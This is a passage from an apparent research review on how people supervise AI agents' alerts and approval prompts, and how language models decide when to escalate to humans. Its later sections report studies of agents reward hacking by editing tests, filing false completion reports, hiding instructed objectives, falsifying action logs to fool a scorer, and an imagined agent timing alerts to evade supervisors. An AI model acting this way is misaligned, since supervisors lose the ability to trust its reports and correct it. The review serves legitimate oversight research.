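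The drug makers had gained control of the alerts' trigger, threshold and wording, all of which an AI agent may also control. They used alerts that looked like neutral medical advice to steer doctors towards a profitable decision, without needing to hide a danger or send too many alerts. Ordinary monitoring of overrides would have helped little, because a doctor who followed a sponsored alert would have counted as accepting good advice.

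The company's admission leaves little doubt about its motive, and the case is strong evidence that whoever controls alerts can distort them for gain. The effect on patients is less certain. The Justice Department said that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after receiving sponsored alerts, but some of them would have written the same prescriptions anyway. A company that sells AI agents could face a similar temptation if its agents advise supervisors on purchases, or on whether to buy more of its services.

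### Causes, outcomes and missing alerts

Hospital records are most reliable for showing how many alerts staff receive, which settings produce them and, if experts check a sample, how many are false. Drew and colleagues' findings on false alarms, for example, do not depend on any theory of alarm fatigue.

Hospital records are less reliable about causes. Patients who set off many alarms differ from those who set off few, and the clinicians who receive the most reminders may have the most complicated patients. Adjusting for recorded differences helps, but the records often leave out interruptions, time pressure and what the clinician already knew. Random assignment deals with this problem, so the trial in nine intensive care units is stronger evidence of causes than much larger collections of override data.

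*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers also lack an agreed way to measure alarm fatigue. Response times, override rates and questionnaires may each measure something different. For example, a nurse may feel exhausted by alarms and still reach every critical one within a minute.

A log of responses to alerts also omits any dangerous prescription that the software failed to flag. A hospital would have to find such cases by reviewing patients' charts or investigating injuries. Records of how supervisors answered an AI agent's alerts would likewise omit the times it should have sent one but didn't. To find those, someone would have to examine the agent's completed work, including tasks on which it never asked for help.

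## Experiments on people who receive alerts

In a laboratory, researchers decide when each danger occurs, so they can count the dangers that triggered no alert, which hospital records leave out. They can also assign people at random to a noisy or a quiet alarm. But these experiments are less realistic, since most participants are students or paid testers and nobody gets hurt if they choose wrongly.

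### Compliance and reliance

People can depend on an alert system in two ways. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting when there is no alert. A supervisor who opens an agent's work because it sent an alert is complying, while one who does other work because the agent hasn't sent an alert is relying on the system.

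Compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are real, and reliance on the share of unflagged actions that are harmless. In the example of 1,000 actions a day, only 8% of Policy A's alerts were real, but 891 of the 892 actions it left unflagged were harmless. Its supervisor has good reason to trust silence and little reason to hurry when an alert arrives. The reverse holds for the agent that hid 47% of dangers in the persuasion example. All its alerts were real, but it hid a danger in 47 of the 947 cases where it sent no alert.

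Over-alerting therefore mainly damages compliance. Each false alert lowers the share of alerts that are real, and a supervisor who investigates one learns that it was false. An agent that under-alerts exploits reliance, because the supervisor is attending to other things when the agent conceals something. Under-alerting doesn't change the share of alerts that are real, so the supervisor keeps trusting them, and nothing at the time shows that the silence was misleading.

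### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none.

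Matching one's response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching is even worse when missed dangers do serious harm. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as stepping in, a person should respond to every alarm even when only 25% are true. Matching would leave three quarters of the true alarms unanswered.

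Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability on 256 students in four experiments. The students ran a simulated chemical plant in which a red light marked a container as faulty and a green light marked it as sound. Between 10% and 90% of the red lights were correct, depending on the group. In the first experiment, students could not check whether a light was correct. Those whose red lights were correct 10% of the time eventually responded to about 16% of them, while those whose red lights were correct 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all.

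Of the 56 students, 35 either responded to at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%, so most individuals were not matching, even though the averages resemble it. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them. A moderate average response rate can therefore hide some people who have almost stopped responding.

The other three experiments let students check a container before deciding, at some cost to their other work.

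| Students | Time needed for a check | Other tasks | Response when only 10% of alarms were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | No check possible | 1 | Ignored most alarms |
| 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Checked almost all |
| 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Still checked most |
| 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignored most again |

Being able to check alarms quickly nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect, even when nine alarms in ten were false. However, students who could check the less accurate alarms completed about 19% fewer orders in their other task than similar groups who could not check. The benefit of checking also shrank once students had a second task. This suggests that evidence a supervisor can verify in seconds may keep an agent's alerts useful even when many are false, but only if the supervisor has time to check.

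The green lights tested reliance. When students had no way to check, all those whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time left nearly all of the lights alone. When students could do the 8-second check, they inspected almost no green lights if 98% were right and about 40% if 93% were right. With the extra task, they inspected only about 9% at the 93% level. The silences of the agent that hides 47% of dangers are safe 95% of the time, which is between 93% and 98%, so a busy supervisor might check very few of them.

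Manzey and colleagues also made it unusually easy to judge the alarm's reliability. Students had 100 practice trials with feedback, and the researchers then told them exactly how often the system was right. However, the payment scheme penalised missed faults and needless interventions equally, so ignoring an alarm that was usually false was often the rational choice. People might be more careful if the penalty for a miss were larger.

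### False alarms compared with misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two kinds of error directly. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its permitted range in 40 of the 80 trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. Some students had no help, and the others had an automated aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected that the gauge was out of range.

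| Aid | Failures it announced, out of 40 | False alarms in the 40 normal trials | Average response time to all failures | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 s | – |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.88 s | 0.37 s |

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, but the false alarms did more harm. Students who received them took more than twice as long to respond to a failure as students with no aid. They still responded to 93% of the true alarms, probably after checking the gauge. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students responded to the miss-prone aid's rare alarms as quickly as to the perfect aid's.

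Students with the miss-prone aid also caught about 95% of the failures that it missed. However, the researchers had told them that the aid would miss failures, they could see the gauge themselves, and the screen showed after every trial whether they had been right. The supervisor of an agent that hides dangers may have none of these advantages, so the result offers limited reassurance about under-alerting.

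False alarms seem to have reduced reliance as well. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But during those periods they controlled the joystick much worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they were still watching the gauge. Dixon and Wickens had seen signs of the same effect in pilots flying simulated drones, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*. An eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, also found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the instruments and away from other tasks. However, Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alarms weakened reliance, although they had not designed their experiments to detect this effect.

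A moderate number of false alarms may be worth having if each one is easy to dismiss and a miss is serious. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that alerts prone to misses hurt performance, while a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved it. In the gauge experiment, by contrast, the aid gave a false alarm in 80% of the normal trials.

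### When an aid does more harm than good

Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid must be right in about 70% of all cases before people do better with it than without it. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, reports results consistent with this estimate. Aids that were right in 85% or 96% of cases improved people's ability to detect a signal, but one that was right in 60% of cases did not.

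The threshold is a rough average, because the type of error also matters. In the gauge experiment, both faulty aids were 60% reliable, but only the one that gave false alarms clearly made students slower than they were with no aid.

It is also a poor test of an agent's alerts, because overall accuracy means little when dangerous actions are rare. Failures occurred in half of the trials in the gauge experiment, but only 1% of actions are dangerous in the 1,000-action example. There, Policy A would pass with 90% accuracy even though 92% of its alerts are false, and an agent that never sends an alert would pass with 99%. Supervisors would learn more from separate figures for alerts and silences, but they would have to judge those figures by the potential harm. If an agent never sends an alert, 99% of its silences are safe, but that rate is unacceptable if the remaining 1% include deleted databases.

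### The 1,053-tester study

The largest experiment described here on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells such an agent. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in coding sessions. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

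Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an automated check that can approve or block an action in place of the user. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands they disagreed on, which is enough to calculate how many both blocked, how many neither blocked, and how many each blocked alone.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
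|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added very little as a second check. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

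Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Even early in a session, testers caught a smaller share of dangers than Turan's simulated reviewer does when most tired.

A gap of 75 percentage points among 1,053 people is far too large to be chance, but it may not apply to people doing their own work. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer with years of work on the same machine might read a prompt more carefully, though perhaps not when facing a deadline.

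The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. The classifier stopped more of these, 89%, but one that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier clearly does not block everything, since one customer reports a denial in only about 10% of sessions. However, Anthropic does not report how often the classifier would have blocked the testers' safe commands, so the study does not show how much useful work it would have interrupted.

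Fatigue may explain the decline from 17% to 5%, but Anthropic does not say that it randomly assigned session length or the position of the dangerous prompt. People who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts. This could produce a decline even if nobody's attention faded. In a stronger test, the experimenters would decide in advance how many prompts each tester sees before the dangerous one and make sure that slow readers also reach it.

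Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason for caution about the results. The company published them when it made the classifier the default setting in its coding product, in a post that also promotes the product for long unattended work. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose what to report. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

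Other evidence makes some real fatigue plausible. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Differences between fast and slow testers cannot explain these accounts, because they describe changes within the same person. The accounts do not measure how many more dangerous requests people approve as a result.

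### Independent studies of approval

People did better in smaller experiments run by researchers outside the AI companies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested 80 volunteers. Each used one of four interfaces to judge 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
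| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Even with the plainest prompt, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, even though many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own and broke the user's instructions only in combination with earlier steps. But the volunteers had no other work to do and made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. If people adjust their vigilance to the share of alerts that are real, as Bliss and colleagues' students did, the rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test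 could explain much of the gap, although the participants and commands also differed.

Better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, about twice as long as the plainest version. The experiment was too short to show whether people would keep reading the fuller prompts after the first hundred.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven overreached, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached,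 to the person. The third group first wrote rules for whether the assistant could take, had to ask about, or could never take four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Who decided first | Prompts per person | Overreaching requests that people approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A language model | 10 | 46% | 54% |
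| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model's filter raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, yet people did not refuse more of those prompts. If needless prompts were the main problem, having fewer of them should have helped. The result shows that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people more careful with those that remain. It does not rule out fatigue over a working day, because eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

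The written rules did not protect people much because most of them left the decision to be made later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a traveller might welcome $12 insurance that they did not request. Late in recruitment, Yan also added participants only to the rules group, so the comparison between groups was not fully randomised.

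In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied reliance by giving 303 people ordinary tasks to complete with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV caused the agent to favour that applicant. Afterwards, they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

Only 8.6% of people who had seen a general warning at the start noticed a deception, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every reply and 25% of those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output looked suspicious. The difference between the last two rates is too small to mean much with only 60 people in each group. Li and colleagues also describe assigning about 100 people to each warning but report rates for groups of 183, 60 and 60, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The low overall rate is more informative, although it measures whether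 people noticed a deception, not whether they would have approved a harmful action.

### Agents that choose when to alert

Researchers controlled the alerts or the deception in all these experiments. The laboratory alarms made errors at fixed rates, Yan's assistant followed a script, and Anthropic's study replaced the text of one prompt. Li and colleagues came closest to testing an adversary, but they prepared their attacks in advance, and the agents did not adapt to how closely each person was watching. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists strategic influence as an open problem in the field and notes that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even if every disclosed fact is true.

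People can adjust to random errors by learning how often an alarm is wrong, as the students in the chemical plant did. But an agent that chose its alerts strategically could send a run of trivial ones just before a dangerous action, stay silent when its supervisor had other work, and report everything on tasks that the supervisor was likely to check. The experiments suggest that people have the weaknesses these tactics would exploit, but they don't show how much an agent could gain by combining the tactics.

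An experiment could measure this by giving supervisors one of two agents that hide the same number of dangers and send the same number of false alerts. The first would do so at random, while the second would learn from each supervisor's responses which timing kept the supervisor from interfering. If supervisors missed more harm with the second agent, the difference would be due to its strategy rather than its error rate. Telling half of the supervisors what the agent was trying to achieve would then test the persuasion model's main assumption, that people who understand an agent's policy draw the right conclusion from its silence. Even the supervisors who were told might trust the agent too much, or become so suspicious that they check everything and have no time for their own work.

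## Tests of when language models escalate

The experiments on people fixed the alerts in advance and measured how supervisors responded. Tests of language models instead put a model in a situation where it would be worth calling a person, and record whether it asks, carries on regardless or misreports what happened.

### Measuring a model's threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on human decisions that were already on record. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. In the first of two turns, the model read the case with a statistical hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and either acted on it or handed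 the decision to a person.

The hint indicated how reliable a prediction was likely to be, so the researchers could compare escalation rates at different levels of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below applies the cost formula (threshold = 1 − c/w) in reverse to show how bad a mistake would have to be for that threshold to be right.

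| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of a mistake that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would hand over most decisions even if its predictions were never wrong. That would be unjustified however harmful a mistake would be. The other six thresholds are more like default settings that nobody chose. They are not errors, because these prompts gave no information about how harmful a mistake would be. They can't be predicted from a model's size or maker. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would lower its agent's threshold by 38 percentage points without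 anyone deciding to.

The single figure is a rough summary because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. Newer models have also superseded all eight, so the wide spread matters more than the exact numbers.

### Whether a model knows how reliable it is

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint about accuracy to find out how accurate the models assumed they were. If a model escalated 40% of loan decisions both without the hint and when the hint put accuracy at 80%, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 80%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

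The 66% figure measures how often models were overconfident, not by how much. The rate varied widely between models, with four overconfident in 75–92% of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most. Overconfidence did not always lead to under-alerting. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, but its threshold was so high that it would still escalate most decisions.

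The inference assumes that a model uses its own sense of accuracy the same way it uses a figure in the prompt, but one result casts doubt on this. In another set of cases, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, six models escalated 68–100% of decisions, and the hint made little difference for most of them. They may have been responding to the subject, regardless of how likely they were to be right. A model that escalates because a topic sounds serious would look underconfident by this method.

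Shaikh estimated a small model's chance of success from how uncertain it was about each word of its answer. The test used 257 short programming tasks, of which the small model solved 62.3%. By the end of an answer, the estimate ranked a random success above a random failure about 76% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Early in the answer, it was barely better than guessing. Partway through, it almost stopped distinguishing successes from failures, because some wrong answers had high confidence and some right ones had low confidence.

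Confident errors are especially harmful because the model gives a wrong answer without alerting a supervisor. In Shaikh's simulation, when 30% of failures produced the same signals as successes, the share of correct final answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model needed help as often as before but escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%.

### Teaching the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the thresholds. They told two models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, let them reason at greater length, or did both. The table shows how often each model then made the choice with the lower expected penalty, which was to escalate whenever the hint indicated an accuracy below 75%.

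| Added to the hint | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost of a mistake | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. Reasoning without the costs improved its predictions but also made it act more often, and the costs helped little unless it could also reason about them.

Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of one review. The trained model chose correctly in 98–100% of cases across all four main tasks, including the film task, which it had not seen in training.

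Without the hint, its score fell to about 84%. Its arithmetic was still right, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The 84% overstates how well the model chose, because some of the six cost ratios tested made the choice easy. When a mistake is counted as 50 times as bad as a review, the threshold for acting is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75%, the model would nearly always act, and it was right only 48–68% of the time.

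The training had taught the model to use an estimate of its reliability, which is a different skill from producing one. An agent at work is rarely told how accurate it will be on the next step, but its operators could record how often it succeeds at each kind of task and put that figure in the prompt. This would work best for routine tasks with a long record and worst for unfamiliar ones, where an agent is most likely to need help.

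### Noticing a problem and acting on it

When a model is asked for a yes-or-no prediction, the prompt invites it to escalate, but in longer tasks the agent has to notice for itself that something is wrong. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* contains 300 software and database tasks, in each of which people removed three to five essential facts or made them unclear. The agent can discover most of these gaps only after it starts work. Four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the facts, but 5–39% when they had to ask for the missing ones.

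The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in database tasks, and the GPT models typically proceeded on a false assumption without noticing the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it recognised in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Better calibration might help an agent that misses gaps, but it would do little for one that notices them and continues.

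Chen and colleagues measured the second problem by marking the step at which an agent's own results showed that only outside help could clear an obstacle. Of the runs with a lasting obstacle, 98.6% reached that point, on average by the eighth step. The agents then made another 39 tool calls on average. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, came after that point. Some of these agents may not have realised that they were stuck, though, because a model can have all the evidence in its log without putting it together.

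Adding a tool for calling a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the further calls to about 17 and the share of runs with unsafe requests after that point from 3.89% to 0.68%. Agents could already stop and mark their work unverified, so the tool may have helped mainly by making stopping look acceptable, but the experiment cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

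The benefit also depended heavily on the model. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, called for help in 82% of runs with a lasting obstacle, while the small Qwen3-Coder 30B did so in under 20%. On a separate set of tasks, Qwen escalated 16.3% of lasting obstacles on its own and 42.5% when a rule-based monitor pointed out the pattern in its results. This suggests Qwen sometimes failed to escalate because it hadn't recognized the pattern.

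Some agents report a problem only after their actions have caused harm. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version was safe to carry out, and the other contained a single change that should have made the agent refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random scores at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50%. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled the flight before finding that no suitable seat was available. They accurately told the user that the rebooking had failed, but the traveller had already lost the original flight.

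Training can improve a model's decisions about when to ask questions, but how often it asks depends on the reward. *HiL-Bench* gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant one. It also gave a final bonus equal to the share of gaps found, or about 0.26 per gap in a typical task. With these rewards, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A supervisor might find that many useless questions tiresome, and would have to change the reward to reduce them. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

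### Offering a channel for reports

Two studies by Gomez test whether agents will report a problem when they could do something harmful instead. The first, *From surveillance to signalling* (2025), put ten models in a scenario that tempts an agent to commit blackmail. The second, *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), reports that adding an escalation channel in the first study cut the rate of harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21%. This large effect comes from a single scenario in which the harmful choice is plainly wrong. A model that suspected a test could easily have guessed which option the testers preferred.

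The 2026 study concerns reward hacking, in which an agent games a test instead of doing the task. Gomez chose nine programming problems whose automatic checkers rejected valid solutions or relied on wrong answers. An agent could write an honest solution that might fail, copy the expected answers into its code, or edit the test files. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, giving 360 runs per condition.

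| What the agent received | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction against reward hacking | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting defects | 15.0% |
| A written policy against reward hacking | 9.7% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% |

The tool alone reduced reward hacking only slightly more than the brief instruction did, and the policy alone reduced it more than either. Using the tool and policy together gave every model its lowest rate and eliminated reward hacking in six of the eight, with no detectable drop in the number of problems solved. All 19 remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reward hacked more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither.

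The tool's effect may come from its instructions rather than from the channel itself, because they advised agents that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez left out six models that rarely hacked in a first screening, so 23.6% is higher than a typical model's rate. The result could also change with a different set of problems, since there were only nine and their hacking rates without any intervention ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

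Most agents that understood the defect still did not use the channel. In the 720 runs where the tool was available, the agents' visible reasoning or code comments correctly identified the defect in 275. Gomez's figures imply that the agents filed an accurate report in only about 80 of those 275 runs, or 29%. They filed another 73 accurate reports in runs where the reasoning had not revealed the defect, so the channel uncovered defects that monitoring missed.

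Of the 154 reports, 153 named the true defect. But Gomez offered the tool only on problems that had a defect, so the study does not show how often agents would report a sound test as faulty. That rate could matter more than the 99% accuracy. If 1 problem in 100 were faulty, and agents reported 26% of the faulty ones, as they did with both the tool and the policy, and 1% of the sound ones, they would file about 26 true reports and 99 false ones per 10,000 problems. About a fifth of the reports would be right.

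### Reports that hide a failure

An agent that can't finish a task may also send a report that makes it look as if it didn't need help. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents whose logs contained "No results found!" still gave firm answers in medicine, finance and other fields. Some wrote a made-up source document and then analysed it as if they had found it.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) compared nine models' reports with records of the models' actions in simulated email, shopping and other applications. One task was to forward a return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created a text file with the label's name, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion, so training agents on that score would reward the false report.

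Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of misleading reports, while Claude Opus 5 had none among the runs that received a clear verdict. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine language models tested, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues assessed only whether a report misled the user about facts in the record, not whether the agent intended to mislead.

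### Training models to admit misconduct

Training may make agents tell the truth when asked, even if they don't volunteer it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answered a factual question incorrectly and then admitted this when asked, while in the rest it answered correctly and confirmed its answer.

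The researchers then gave the model tasks with a hidden second objective, such as booking flights only on one expensive airline or sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told it to keep the objective secret. Before training, it always denied having one. Afterwards, it admitted the objective almost every time, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines catching real objectives and avoiding false confessions, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. The model disclosed details less reliably, and further questions brought out between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task.

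False confessions raise the same problem as false defect reports. If 1 task in 1,000 involved a hidden objective, a 1% false-confession rate would produce about ten false confessions for each true one.

The training changed only the model's answers to questions. The model still pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before and evaded an automated monitor as often, so its supervisor would learn nothing without asking and might learn too late. The objectives also came from the model's instructions, and a model might be less able to describe an objective it acquired in training. Some of the apparent honesty may even be disobedience, because the training made the model generally less likely to put its operator's instructions above a user's (61%, down from 72%).

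A more serious problem with the method is that practice at giving false answers apparently taught the model to give more of them. Li, Phuong and Tan found no significant loss of performance on three difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning. But in a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried simpler factual questions that the original model could answer. The model trained by the 2025 method got 43% of them wrong and their own version got 48% wrong, compared with 9% for the original model.

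Chaurasia and colleagues then tried a gentler variant, training the model to admit errors it already made on its own. The resulting model had an error rate of only 11% and passed the honesty check it had trained on, but it did poorly in new settings. When instructed to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, the model trained with the harsher method confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. With the gentler method, the difference was only 5 points. All these results come from one model, GPT-4.1.

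Developers can leave the working agent unchanged and have a trained copy answer questions about its record. Li, Phuong and Tan found that this method still detected hidden objectives well, but it drew out fewer details and performed poorly when the instructions included an innocent cover story.

### Mistaken and strategic silence

An agent's silence is strategic if it withholds an alert to avoid a supervisor's possible interference. To show this, a test would have to keep the danger the same and vary only the supervisor's likely response. If the agent reported a fault to a supervisor who would fix it but not to one who would cancel the task, ignorance of the fault could not explain its silence. None of the tests described here makes this comparison.

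Several tests come close to showing strategic deception. The untrained GPT-4.1 concealed its hidden objective when questioned, which shows that a model can keep a secret, but it had been instructed to do so. Li, Phuong and Tan also cite earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 model mostly denied harmful actions, such as disabling oversight, when questioned about them. *DecepEval* (2026) compared agents with and without an incentive to mislead, and found more deception with the incentive in all three types of task. In one coding case, the agent understood the defect it was asked to fix but overstated how much of the work was complete. The increase in deception is better evidence of strategy than a single false report, because the incentive would not obviously make honest confusion more common. But the incentive could also have changed what the agents thought their users wanted to hear.

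The Hugging Face incident provides evidence from outside a designed test of honesty. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained some falsified material. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read those records and lower their scores. They deliberately concealed their actions from the scorer, but this does not show that they kept quiet to stop a human from intervening. Few of them considered telling a human at all.

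### From the test to ordinary use

The training in *HiL-Bench* and the cost calculation in the film task both showed that some escalation skills carry over to new tasks. Other results are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in database tasks but only 35% in software tasks, and the share of its questions that were relevant fell from 54% to 26%. The gentler honesty training worked on its own check but failed elsewhere. A good score is therefore only weak evidence of how a model will escalate on different tasks, though it is fair evidence for similar ones.

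Situations that warrant an alert are also far more common in the tests than in ordinary work. Every task in *HiL-Bench* has gaps, every problem that Gomez used to test the reporting tool was faulty, and half of Liu and colleagues' tasks call for restraint. This makes under-alerting easy to measure, but the results are of little help in estimating how many needless alerts the same agent would send over a month of routine work. The supervisors are unrealistic too. The "human" in *HiL-Bench* is a language model that answers every relevant question immediately, no matter how many the agent asks.

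A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Li, Phuong and Tan cite research showing that models can often tell when they are being evaluated, so a good score may reflect only a model's best behaviour. A model may instead mistake real work for a test. Gomez describes an Anthropic review of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems after explaining away signs that the targets were real. An agent that makes this mistake may see no reason to alert anyone.

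Operators can test an agent on their own tasks, most of them uneventful, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Needless alerts are easy to measure. If an agent completes 300 ordinary tasks without sending a needless alert, its operator can be about 95% sure that it sends them in fewer than 1% of such tasks. Missed dangers are harder to measure because someone has to plant each danger convincingly. An agent that sends an alert for all ten planted dangers could still miss about a quarter of such dangers.

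## Records of automated systems that call for human help

Records of ordinary use cover real work, supervisors and consequences. But unlike a test in which researchers plant a danger and check whether the agent reports it, they don't come with a list of what the agent should have reported. Companies that sell coding agents log how often the agents stop and how users reply. Operators of self-driving cars are accountable to regulators and accident investigators, so some of their failures are documented almost second by second.

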